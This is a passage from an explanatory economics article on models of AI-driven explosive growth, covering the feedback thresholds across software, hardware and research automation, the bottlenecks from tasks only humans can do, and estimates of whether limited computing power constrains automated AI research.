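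With q at 0.4, the right mix is equal improvements in both fields. A 2 per cent improvement in each raises yearly progress by 1.8 per cent, so the largest eigenvalue is 0.9 and growth fades. The explosive example has a largest eigenvalue of 1.1 and a round-trip figure of 1.44. These two measures are always on the same side of one if each field would fade on its own.

### One AI workforce for every sector

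In the calibrated model, the sectors affect one another mainly through a shared supply of AI labour:

AI workforce = software efficiency × hardware efficiency × spending on chips

Better software or better chips give the economy more AI workers for the same money, and higher output pays for more chips. AI workers do a share of the tasks that people used to do, and this share can differ between sectors.

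To find the condition for an explosion, increase the AI workforce by 1 per cent and follow the effects through each sector in turn.

1. Software research effort rises by 1 per cent times the automated share of software research. With r at 1, software efficiency eventually rises by the same amount.
2. Hardware research works the same way, but with r at 5 the gain is five times as large.
3. General research has an r of 0.32. As in the single-sector economy, reinvestment divides the gain in output by labour's share of income, here 0.6, so the final gain is 0.32/0.6, or 0.53, times the automated share.
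4. In production, AI workers add to labour directly. Labour's share of 0.6 reduces the immediate effect on output, but reinvestment divides by 0.6 again, so the final gain in output equals the automated share.

Every one of these gains adds to the AI workforce one for one, so the condition for explosive growth is that they sum to more than 1:

1 × software share + 5 × hardware share + 0.53 × general research share + 1 × production share > 1

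The sum on the left, referred to below as the score, is the percentage increase in the AI workforce that an initial 1 per cent increase eventually produces. It is the same idea as the "loop gain" in Jones. Without the software and hardware terms, the condition reduces to the one for a single-sector economy with reinvestment.

The economic part of the loop can run without first raising GDP. Cunningham and colleagues point out that output in such a model can also mean the revenue of a single AI company, which buys more chips as its products improve. They report that revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, although outside investors still fund most of the spending. They also include a loop that needs no better algorithms, in which more capable AI raises output, which funds the computing power to train even more capable AI.

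### Three ways to cross the threshold

If machines take over the same share of tasks in every sector, the score is 7.53 times that share. It passes 1 when the share reaches 13 per cent. If they take over tasks only in software and hardware research, the threshold is one sixth, or 17 per cent. In the third case, machines do all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in each other sector, which gives a score of

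1 + 0.05 × (5 + 0.53 + 1) = 1.33

Hardware accounts for two thirds of the score in the uniform case. If hardware research were not automated at all, the other three sectors would have to automate 40 per cent of their tasks instead of 13 per cent. Hardware matters so much because its record of improvement is so good and because better chips increase the AI workforce available to every sector.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in the production of final goods. The formula instead gives five times the effect of automating a production task and nearly ten times the effect of automating a general research task.

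Fully automating software alone gives a score of 1 × 1, which is exactly the threshold. Automating any tasks elsewhere as well then makes growth explosive in the model. Automating all of production, but no research, also scores exactly 1. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so output doubles when inputs double. The software value is less well founded, because it is a rounded estimate of r and the evidence allows values well above and below 1.

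Automation also raises growth before the economy reaches the threshold. An initial gain comes back multiplied by the score, then by the score again, and so on. The total effect is

1 + score + score² + … = 1/(1 − score)

Automating 4 per cent of tasks everywhere gives a score of 0.30 and a multiplier of 1.4. At 8 per cent the multiplier is 2.5, and at 12 per cent it is 10. The effect on steady growth is slightly smaller, because that growth still comes from an expanding human population, which now does fewer of the tasks. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 per cent would double the steady growth rate of output. The economy would still be below the threshold at that point, but automating a few more per cent of tasks would take it across.

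### How much the thresholds depend on the estimates

The estimate of returns to hardware research comes from decades in which chip makers could keep shrinking transistors. Forethought starts from the same figure of 5. People's thinking is perhaps 60 per cent of the input to hardware research, so Forethought lowers the return on thinking alone to 3. It then doubles this to 6, because more computing power can also train more capable systems, and lowers it to about 4, because the easiest improvements are gone. It suggests a further reduction because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. The table shows the effect of lower values.

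| r for hardware | Threshold, all sectors equally | Threshold, software and hardware research only | Score, all software research and 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 17% | 1.33 |
| 3 | 18% | 25% | 1.23 |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 1.13 |
| 0 | 40% | 100% | 1.08 |

The thresholds in the middle columns depend heavily on hardware, but the score in the last case stays above 1 even if nobody can improve chips further. With hardware back at 5, automation elsewhere contributes 0.33 to that score, so it stays above 1 only if r for software is above 0.67.

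Evidence about software is weaker, partly because Davidson and colleagues have to use returns from other software fields, such as chess engines and computer vision. The October 2026 estimate for running AI models has a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52. At the bottom, the score is 0.78 and growth fades, while at the top, automating 40 per cent of software research would be enough for an explosion even with no automation anywhere else.

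These thresholds all assume an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which makes the 13 per cent figure much less plausible for a real company than in the model. Suppose AI workers do 13 per cent of a sector's tasks and their number rises a thousandfold. The sector's effective labour then rises about 2.5-fold, even though people do the other 87 per cent of tasks no faster than before. A millionfold rise in AI workers raises effective labour sixfold. Davidson and colleagues say that an elasticity of one rules out bottlenecks from human tasks. They consider these bottlenecks an important part of the economics of AI, and they study a version of the model that includes them.

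The same assumption affects how to measure automation. When the elasticity is one and companies divide their budgets efficiently, the machines' share of tasks equals their share of the cost of those tasks. Their share of completed tasks by count can be very different, since machines may do many cheap tasks and few expensive ones. The 26 per cent that Anthropic reported for its own research therefore can't be used directly as a software share of 0.26.

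Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no data on how much AI companies spend running AI for their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but that doesn't show how large the share has become.

Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate the present strength of the software loop from what engineers say about AI's effect on their productivity. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They put r at about 1 and estimate that a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. On these estimates, the software loop can sustain an acceleration by itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The engineers' reports imply a gain of about 9 per cent per point since the launch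 of coding agents, although the effect has been growing.

Multiplying the three figures gives a software loop of about 0.6 today. In the formula, the missing 0.4 could come from automating just 8 per cent of hardware research. It is hard to believe the economy is this close to explosive growth. The calculation relies on engineers' own estimates of their productivity, the historical returns to chip research and the assumption that there are no bottlenecks. An error in any of the three could make the gap much larger.

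### From the threshold to a date

Checking the condition requires only the returns to research, labour's share of income and the automated shares. Calculating the date when the model reaches infinity also requires starting growth rates, investment rates, separate values of λ and β, and a schedule for automation.

Davidson and colleagues simulate automation as one-time shocks, in which the automated share jumps to a new level and stays there. The times below are measured from the last shock.

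| Automation | Score | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 years |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 years |

The score determines whether growth eventually explodes, but a higher score doesn't always mean an earlier explosion. The last case has a lower score than the second but reaches the singularity three years sooner, probably because AI software already improves much faster than chips or general technology, and full automation puts the whole AI workforce to work on software.

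The six years are counted from the point when machines have taken over all software research and 5 per cent of tasks everywhere else, and the model doesn't predict when that will be. The model also assumes that automation jumps to these levels and then stops, which wouldn't happen in practice. A gradual rise would delay the first effects, while automation beyond these levels would strengthen the feedback loop later.

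The simulations use investment rates of 41 and 25 per cent of output, both higher than the roughly one fifth that the United States invests. Investment rates don't appear in the condition because, as long as they stay constant, they change the speed of the loop without changing how strongly each improvement feeds into the next. They do affect the date at which the model reaches infinity, because halving the investment rate at a given level of output halves the number of new machines each year.

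A numerical simulation also can't run to infinity, so Davidson and colleagues treat growth above 200 per cent a year as an approximation to the singularity. At that rate output triples every year. The time left before the singularity depends on the shape of the path. On a hyperbola with ε = 1, it would be about 11 months, but with ε = 0.1 it would be nine years. The approximation is therefore least reliable close to the threshold, where Davidson and colleagues warn that output may take many decades to diverge. They describe the six-year result as an illustrative calculation without bottlenecks.

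Economists who accept the theory can still expect slow growth for a long time. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that even a slightly extended textbook model can produce an AI-driven explosion with seemingly harmless parameter values. But they think growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline. One reason is that double-digit growth needs fast automation across the whole economy, not just rapid progress in AI capabilities. They have bet that growth in American output per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They could win even if the economy crosses the threshold before then, because in the simulation the singularity is still 16 years away at 15 per cent automation.

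## Allowing for tasks that machines cannot do

In that simulation, output becomes infinite even though people still do 85 per cent of tasks at their usual speed. This can happen only because the model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks to one. With a lower elasticity, the feedback weakens as machines multiply, so the earlier tests for partial automation, which assume that its strength is fixed, can give the wrong answer.

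Charles Jones gives an example of such a shortage in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

### Combining two tasks

Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks. People choose what to test, and machines run the tests. At first each task gets 100 units of work a day, and total research effort is also 100. Then the machines start doing far more work.

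The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If machine work becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to human work, a laboratory that spends its money well will raise its ratio of machine work to human work by σ per cent. The table shows total effort when people still do 100 units of work.

| σ | How the two amounts combine | Machines do 1,000 | Machines do 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
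| 0 | the smaller of the two | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | harmonic mean | 182 | just under 200 |
| 1 | geometric mean | 316 | 10,000 |
| 2 | square of the average square root | 433 | 255,000 |

The harmonic mean also gives a driver's average speed. Someone who drives half the distance at 100 kilometres an hour and the other half at 1,000 averages 182. No speed on the second half can bring the average up to 200, because the driver would have to finish the whole trip in the time the first half took.

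With many tasks, let machines do a share f of them. M is the total amount of AI labour and L the total amount of human labour, so each automated task gets M/f units of work and each human task gets L/(1−f). Research effort is then

E = [f × (M/f)^ρ + (1−f) × (L/(1−f))^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the machine term shrinks towards zero as M grows. Only the human term remains, and effort approaches a ceiling:

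largest possible E = L / (1−f)^(1/(1−σ))

This ceiling rises in proportion to the number of people, and adding machines does not raise it. If the number of people and their share of tasks stay fixed, effort eventually stops growing. Technology then grows as it would with a constant number of researchers, so there is no singularity for any β ≥ 0, even where fully automated research would produce one.

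The ceiling can still be very high. The table gives it as a multiple of what the same people could do without machines.

| Tasks machines do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 59 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 | 760,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 | 580 billion |

The value of 0.61 is the baseline in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which considers values from 0 to 0.83. Other calibrated models of AI and growth use 0.5 to 0.67. These figures draw on estimates of how easily the whole economy replaces labour with capital, but nobody has measured how easily one research task can replace another. Even on the narrower question of how easily research labour can replace computing power, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gets opposite answers from two versions of its model.

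### Why the feedback weakens

Let ε now stand for the percentage rise in research effort when AI labour rises by 1 per cent. With σ at one, ε always equals the automated share f. In general

ε/(1−ε) = (f/(1−f))^(1/σ) × (L/M)^((1−σ)/σ)

so for any σ below one, ε falls as AI labour grows relative to human labour. The thresholds in the earlier tests still apply at any given moment if ε takes the place of the automated share. The software loop, for instance, accelerates as long as r × ε is above one.

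This makes a large difference to the economy with 15 per cent automation in every sector, which had a score of 1.13. Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines initially do as much work on each of their tasks as people do on each of theirs. The score then falls to the threshold of 1 once AI labour has grown by about 15 per cent, very soon after the feedback begins, and to 0.61 once AI labour has doubled. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening". *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds similar weak links into its model of the American economy.

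Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows the same weakening in the budget of a single laboratory. If machines become 1 per cent more productive at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by 1 per cent times the machines' share of research spending. If σ is 0.5, machines do half the tasks, and a dollar buys as much machine work as human work, half the budget goes to machines. Their share falls to 9 per cent when a dollar buys 100 times as much machine work as human work, and to 1 per cent when it buys 10,000 times as much. The share falls because the laboratory already has nearly all the machine work it can use, so it spends what it saves on people.

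This is a form of Baumol's cost disease. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, including many services, take up a larger share. Farmers produce far more food than they used to, but people spend a smaller share of their income on it. As Aghion and colleagues put it, growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They point out that computers have become about 10^11 times as fast since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

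### Automation at a steady pace

The ceiling depends on how many tasks are left for people, and that number can shrink. Aghion and colleagues first consider a single increase in the automated share of research. With σ below one and β above zero, it raises the level of technology but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. They then let machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. In the notation used here, long-run growth is

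growth rate of A = r × (fraction automated each year/(1−σ) + growth rate of human researchers)

If σ is 0.5, halving the number of human tasks quadruples the ceiling, because each remaining task gets twice as many people and there are half as many slow tasks to hold back the rest. If machines take over 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, effective research effort grows by 4 per cent a year even with a constant number of researchers. With the whole economy's r of 0.32, that adds 1.3 percentage points to annual growth.

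Growth is therefore higher but still bounded, even though the automated share of tasks approaches 100 per cent. In a similar simulation of the production of goods, machines end up doing almost all the tasks, yet their owners receive only about a third of income. Workers receive the other two thirds for doing a share of the tasks that shrinks towards zero, because those tasks are scarce.

### How fast automation would have to be

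Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation is fast enough. More AI labour lowers ε, but more automation raises it, and the feedback keeps its strength if the second effect is at least as large. From the formula for ε, this requires

growth rate of f/(1−f) ≥ (1−σ) × growth rate of M/L

If σ is 0.5 and AI labour doubles every year relative to human labour, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks has to double every two years. The table starts with machines doing half the tasks. The last two columns compare research effort on this schedule with research effort if automation stops at 50 per cent.

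| Year | AI labour relative to human labour | Automated share needed | Effort on schedule | Effort if automation stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 67% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 97% | 272 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1 million | 99.9% | 263,000 | 2.0 |

On schedule, ε stays at 0.5 throughout. If automation stops, ε falls to 0.06 by year 4 and to 0.001 by year 10.

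Aghion and colleagues had already derived this speed of automation as the one that keeps the machines' share of income constant. They called it a knife-edge condition because automation has to slow down at exactly the right rate to keep that share constant. Automation can be faster than this and still allow an explosion. In their simulation of the constant-share case, with technology improving by 2 per cent a year for reasons outside the model, economic growth kept accelerating for as long as automation slowed at that rate.

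Their bounded growth and the explosion in Davidson and colleagues therefore come from different assumptions about the pace of automation. A constant pace is enough when AI labour grows at a constant rate, but before a singularity AI labour grows faster and faster. If it doubles every month, the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks has to halve every two months. As AI labour approaches infinity, the automated share has to approach 100 per cent by the same date.

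Automation could speed up in this way if AI progress itself causes it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that each 1 per cent improvement in technology reduces the share of tasks only people can do by μ (mu) per cent. If the same improvement also adds 1 per cent to AI labour, a singularity requires both

r > 1 and r × μ > 1 − σ

The first condition is the familiar test for fully automated research, and it must hold however fast tasks are automated. Automation spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks without adding to it, and research effort can never exceed the sum of human and AI labour. The second condition is that the ceiling must rise fast enough. This is slightly easier to meet than the condition for keeping ε constant, because when r is above one, a rapidly rising ceiling can sustain the acceleration even while ε falls.

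With σ at 0.5 and r at 1.25, for example, μ has to be above 0.4. Each doubling of the level of technology must then automate at least 24 per cent of the tasks that still need humans. Some tasks can still need humans at any finite level of technology, but machines must eventually be able to do each of them.

### Whether automation is that fast

Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so the paper estimates μ indirectly from METR's time horizons. It assumes that machines take over tasks in order of how long the tasks take humans. In METR's set of 96 tasks, the amount of work in longer tasks falls off at a rate that suggests each doubling of the time horizon would automate about 60 per cent of the remaining human work.

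The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and the paper attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. These figures imply that software progress alone halves the human share of research about every seven months. With σ at 0.61 and AI efficiency growing at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, halving the human share about every two years would be enough to keep ε from falling. The paper finds that the second condition holds in 85 per cent of its simulations, so r is more likely than the speed of automation to prevent an explosion.

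The 85 per cent figure deserves little weight, because the method assumes that longer tasks are harder and that nothing else makes a task hard. If choosing a good research direction is hard for some other reason, a longer time horizon may not help machines do it. The assumed pattern of task lengths also rules out tasks that only humans can ever do, and the method extrapolates from tasks with clear scores to projects far longer than any in the test.

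In the GovAI paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on this point indirect. They know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would limit progress.

Anthropic's figures show why early progress is weak evidence about this. When the share of research that AI completed with little supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent, the ratio of unautomated to automated work fell from 99 to 2.8. That is about five halvings in five months, which looks extremely fast. But the human share fell only from 99 to 74 per cent, and with σ at 0.5 that raises the ceiling on research effort by a factor of just 1.8. The later halvings matter most, and by then the remaining tasks are the ones that machines have repeatedly failed to take over.

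Anthropic could provide better evidence. It has divided its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it publishes only the totals. Ratings for each category over several years would show whether AI is making any progress in automating the hardest ones.

### How far growth can go before it stops

The reply concedes that if people must do some fixed share of tasks forever, those tasks eventually stop the explosion. How much growth can happen before then depends on how small that share is.

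Progress returns to its original pace when the extra research effort no longer outweighs the greater difficulty of finding ideas. By then, technology has improved by at most

(ceiling on effort / original effort)^r

The table applies this with σ at 0.5 and a constant number of people, who did all the research at the start.

| Tasks that stay human | Ceiling on effort | Improvement in technology, r = 1.07 | Improvement in technology, r = 0.32 |
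|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 times | 138 times | 4.4 times |
| 1% | 10,000 times | 19,000 times | 19 times |
| 0.1% | 1 million times | 2.6 million times | 83 times |

The first r is the estimate for running AI models and the second is for the whole economy. In software, even a bottleneck of 10 per cent would allow an enormous improvement, and physical limits might well stop progress before a bottleneck of 0.1 per cent did. In the wider economy the same bottlenecks matter much more.

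Progress stops accelerating well before it returns to its original pace. In the software loop, acceleration ends when ε falls to 1/r. With r at 1.386, σ at 0.5 and machines doing 99 per cent of tasks, this happens when AI labour is about 3,800 times human labour. A company with 2,000 human researchers and the 20 million artificial ones that GovAI estimates would have a ratio of 10,000, which is past that point. It would have about 5,000 times its original research effort, but its progress would be slowing down unless it automated more tasks.

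Full automation removes the human bottleneck, and the test for fully automated research applies again, but other bottlenecks may remain. Aghion and colleagues note that machines could do a task without being able to improve it much. Power stations, for example, can't exceed the efficiency that the laws of thermodynamics allow, however intelligent their designers are. If such a task is essential, it limits growth in the same way as a task that only humans can do.

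### Recognising the assumption in a model

A model assumes the bottleneck away if output or research effort goes to infinity as the number of machines does, even though the number of people is fixed and they still have tasks to do. This happens in the reinvestment model because its production function, A × K^α × L^(1−α), has the form economists call Cobb-Douglas. Another sign of the assumption is that the machines' share of spending stays the same however cheap they become.

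An elasticity above one is an even stronger assumption. Aghion and colleagues show that growth then explodes under fairly general conditions, even without new automation, because research no longer requires people. They take this as one reason to treat an elasticity below one as the natural case.

The software loop with E = C × A includes no human labour. That is reasonable if machines do everything, but the loop can't describe a laboratory that has automated 90 per cent of its work.

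A model can also rule out a singularity by assumption. With an elasticity below one and a fixed automated share, none is possible, whatever the evidence on r. An economist who uses such a model to argue against an explosion still has to explain why automation would stop.

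## Testing whether computing power limits software research

A company that has automated every research task still needs computers to test its ideas. In the simplest model of the software loop, research effort consists only of thinking, so doubling the number of artificial researchers doubles the effort, even if the number of chips for experiments stays the same. If experiments matter as much as thinking, 20 million artificial researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

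### Adding experiments to the software loop

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* makes research effort depend on two inputs:

E = [s × K^ρ + (1−s) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

K is the computing power that runs experiments, L is cognitive labour, and s is the weight on computing. The function has the same form as the one for human and machine tasks, but σ is now the elasticity of substitution between computing power and thinking. People and AI systems that can fully replace them both supply cognitive labour:

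L = human researchers + C × A

C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, K and C stay constant while L eventually grows in proportion to A. There are three cases:

- If σ is above 1, thinking can replace experiments, and E eventually grows in proportion to A. There is a singularity if r is above 1, as in the simple loop.
- If σ equals 1, E is K^s × L^(1−s), which grows only as fast as A^(1−s). A singularity requires r × (1−s) to be above 1.
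- If σ is below 1, E approaches a ceiling proportional to K. A singularity then requires β to be below zero.

Whitfill and Wu think a β below zero is fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then already produce an explosion. A company could raise the ceiling by moving chips from AI researchers to experiments, but if it starts with an even split, this can at most double K, the computing power used for experiments.

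The middle case also requires a high r for growth to reach infinity in finite time. In the OpenAI figures used earlier to estimate r, computing made up about 67 per cent of research spending. If spending shares are the right weights, r would have to be above 3. The estimate was 0.96 with both inputs counted, and only 1.6 after allowing for ideas from outside the company.

### Estimating the elasticity from company budgets

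A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible uses more computing per researcher when computing gets cheaper relative to wages. The size of this response reveals σ:

log(K / researchers) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of computing)

If wages double relative to the price of computing and companies respond with four times as much computing per researcher, σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu estimated this equation for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. They assume that AI itself did no research in those years. Their method controls for lasting differences between companies, so the estimate of σ comes from changes within each company over time.

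The data vary in quality. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and don't separate researchers from other staff. Financial statements give good wage figures for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, but the other wage figures come from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of computing is the rental price of the chips each company probably used, adjusted for their speed. The estimate of research computing is the weakest. The paper sets it at one third of the computing used to train each company's published models, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

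The resulting σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. On this estimate, thinking can replace computing quite easily, and a fixed stock of chips would not prevent an explosion.

### Total computing power or experiments at full scale

The first version of the model treats a unit of computing as equally useful in any year. But a test that was informative for a small model in 2016 may tell researchers little about a model thousands of times larger. The second version therefore replaces K with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models:

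number of experiments = x × research computing / training computing

The factor x describes how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a company uses a third as much computing power for research as for training, that is enough for only a third of one full-size experiment. If tests a thousandth of the size are good enough, x is 1,000 and the company can run 333 of them.

This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data errors. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

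The same data can give opposite answers depending on whether we measure computing or full-size experiments. In an invented example, computing becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and companies use 100 times as much of it per researcher. They have moved strongly towards the cheaper input, so σ is 2. If the largest training run also grows 1,000-fold, a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and companies run a tenth as many per researcher. They have cut back much less than the price rose, so σ is 0.5.

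| Sample or method | σ, total computing power | σ, full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The last row uses only the part of the wage changes that local pay for skilled workers predicts. This addresses the possibility that better research methods raised both wages and computing per researcher. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test, but the estimate of 0.89 is below one, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out a value of one.

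Adding the size of training runs to the equation lowered σ from 2.58 to −0.10. If the first version were right, σ should not have changed, so this counts against it. But the second version also has a serious flaw. Research computing is always a third of training computing in these data, so the number of full-size experiments never changes, and the paper concedes that this estimate could be badly wrong. Neither number is good evidence for a particular σ. The comparison does show that the estimate depends heavily on whether researchers are assumed to need full-scale experiments.

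### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Research labor and the number of experiments then both grow during an explosion.

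To put this argument into the model, suppose each doubling of A lets the same chips run 2^q times as many useful experiments. The table shows the r needed for a singularity if β is above zero and computing and thinking have equal weight.

| σ | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Below 1 | no singularity | 2 | 1 |

If q is 1, the elasticity σ doesn't affect the condition, because thinking and experiments grow together and neither becomes scarce. The debate over σ matters only to the extent that q is below 1.

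If q is above zero, the estimates of σ would also change, because the effective price of an experiment would have fallen faster than the price of computing. If q is 1 and algorithms improved as fast as computing became cheaper relative to wages, the true σ would be 1.79 rather than the estimated 2.58. The correction moves an estimate closer to one but always leaves it on the same side of one.

Running the same experiment now takes less computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But researchers want to improve the latest models. Better algorithms make the experiments and the final training run more effective in the same proportion, so the number of full-size experiments stays the same and q is zero.

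Forethought replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments at smaller and smaller fractions of full size. It also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of near-full-size experiments that supply can support has fallen over the past decade. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

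This is a good argument against the strictest form of the bottleneck, but growing computing power may have kept progress going. GovAI notes that some improvements depend on scale. The transformer, for example, gives large gains in big training runs and relatively small ones in small runs. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may therefore have required growth in computing power, which an explosion on fixed chips would not have.

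Small tests also become less reliable as scale increases. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses this problem for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a network for each input. Automated researchers with small experiment budgets might test such an idea, see little benefit and abandon it. They could avoid this by getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, which would make x rise with A. GovAI also mentions algorithmic progress that needs no experiments and approaches that rely less on computing. Nobody has measured how much any of these would raise q.

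### Applying factory estimates to AI research

Before Whitfill and Wu's estimates, the debate relied mostly on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought puts the range of economic estimates at roughly 0.45 to 0.87.

The next table shows how much faster research would go with more cognitive labour and the same computing power, if the two inputs start with equal weight, λ is 1 and each experiment needs as much computing power as before.

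| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 100,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

Forethought objects that factory data can't support such a long extrapolation, since the ratio of labour to capital in these studies often varies by only a factor of about two. Doubling cognitive labour would speed research up 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.41-fold if σ is 1, so a small error in measuring that difference would greatly change the prediction for a thousandfold increase in labour. But a function that is unreliable when extrapolated this far can't show that the bottleneck is weak either.

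The other objections are reasons to expect a higher σ. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to redesign production around the input that has become plentiful. Fast artificial researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. Factory studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how fast progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast.

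Forethought also considers ceilings below 10 implausible, after discussing with AI researchers what they could do with unlimited thinking. Researchers could choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones, stop failures early and optimise every piece of software. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of running an experiment at a thousandth of the size. These arguments are reasonable, but the ceiling is still a matter of judgement, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low one.

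It estimates that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, and concludes that limited computing power would probably not block the early stages of an explosion. That conclusion is sound for the speed of research but not necessarily for its acceleration. Suppose σ is 0.83, r is 2.5 and the computing power needed per experiment doesn't fall. The feedback is then strong enough to accelerate research only until cognitive labour has grown 7.6-fold. If automation raised cognitive labour 10,000-fold at once, research would jump to about 15 times its previous pace and then slow down. A lasting acceleration would need a σ closer to 1, a higher r or experiments that use less computing power.

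Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone will multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks. It calls these numbers very tentative.

### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

Recent work on AI companies mostly assumes a σ of one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* models the pace of software research as

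labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Labour here means how much faster employees work. If they work four times as fast, software research becomes 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress becomes only 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress would require employees to work 5.3 times as fast. Redwood considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the required speed-up falls from 21-fold at 0.3 to 3.7-fold at 0.7.

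For its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks (1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis), and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check how it reached that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

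Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much labour must have sped up to produce a doubling. Because larger training runs also contribute to progress, software research must have sped up two- to threefold. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold because faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

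The match is encouraging for the model but doesn't determine its exponents. With a labour exponent of 0.3, a two- to threefold gain in software research would need a 10- to 39-fold gain in labour, a range that also includes a twelvefold gain.

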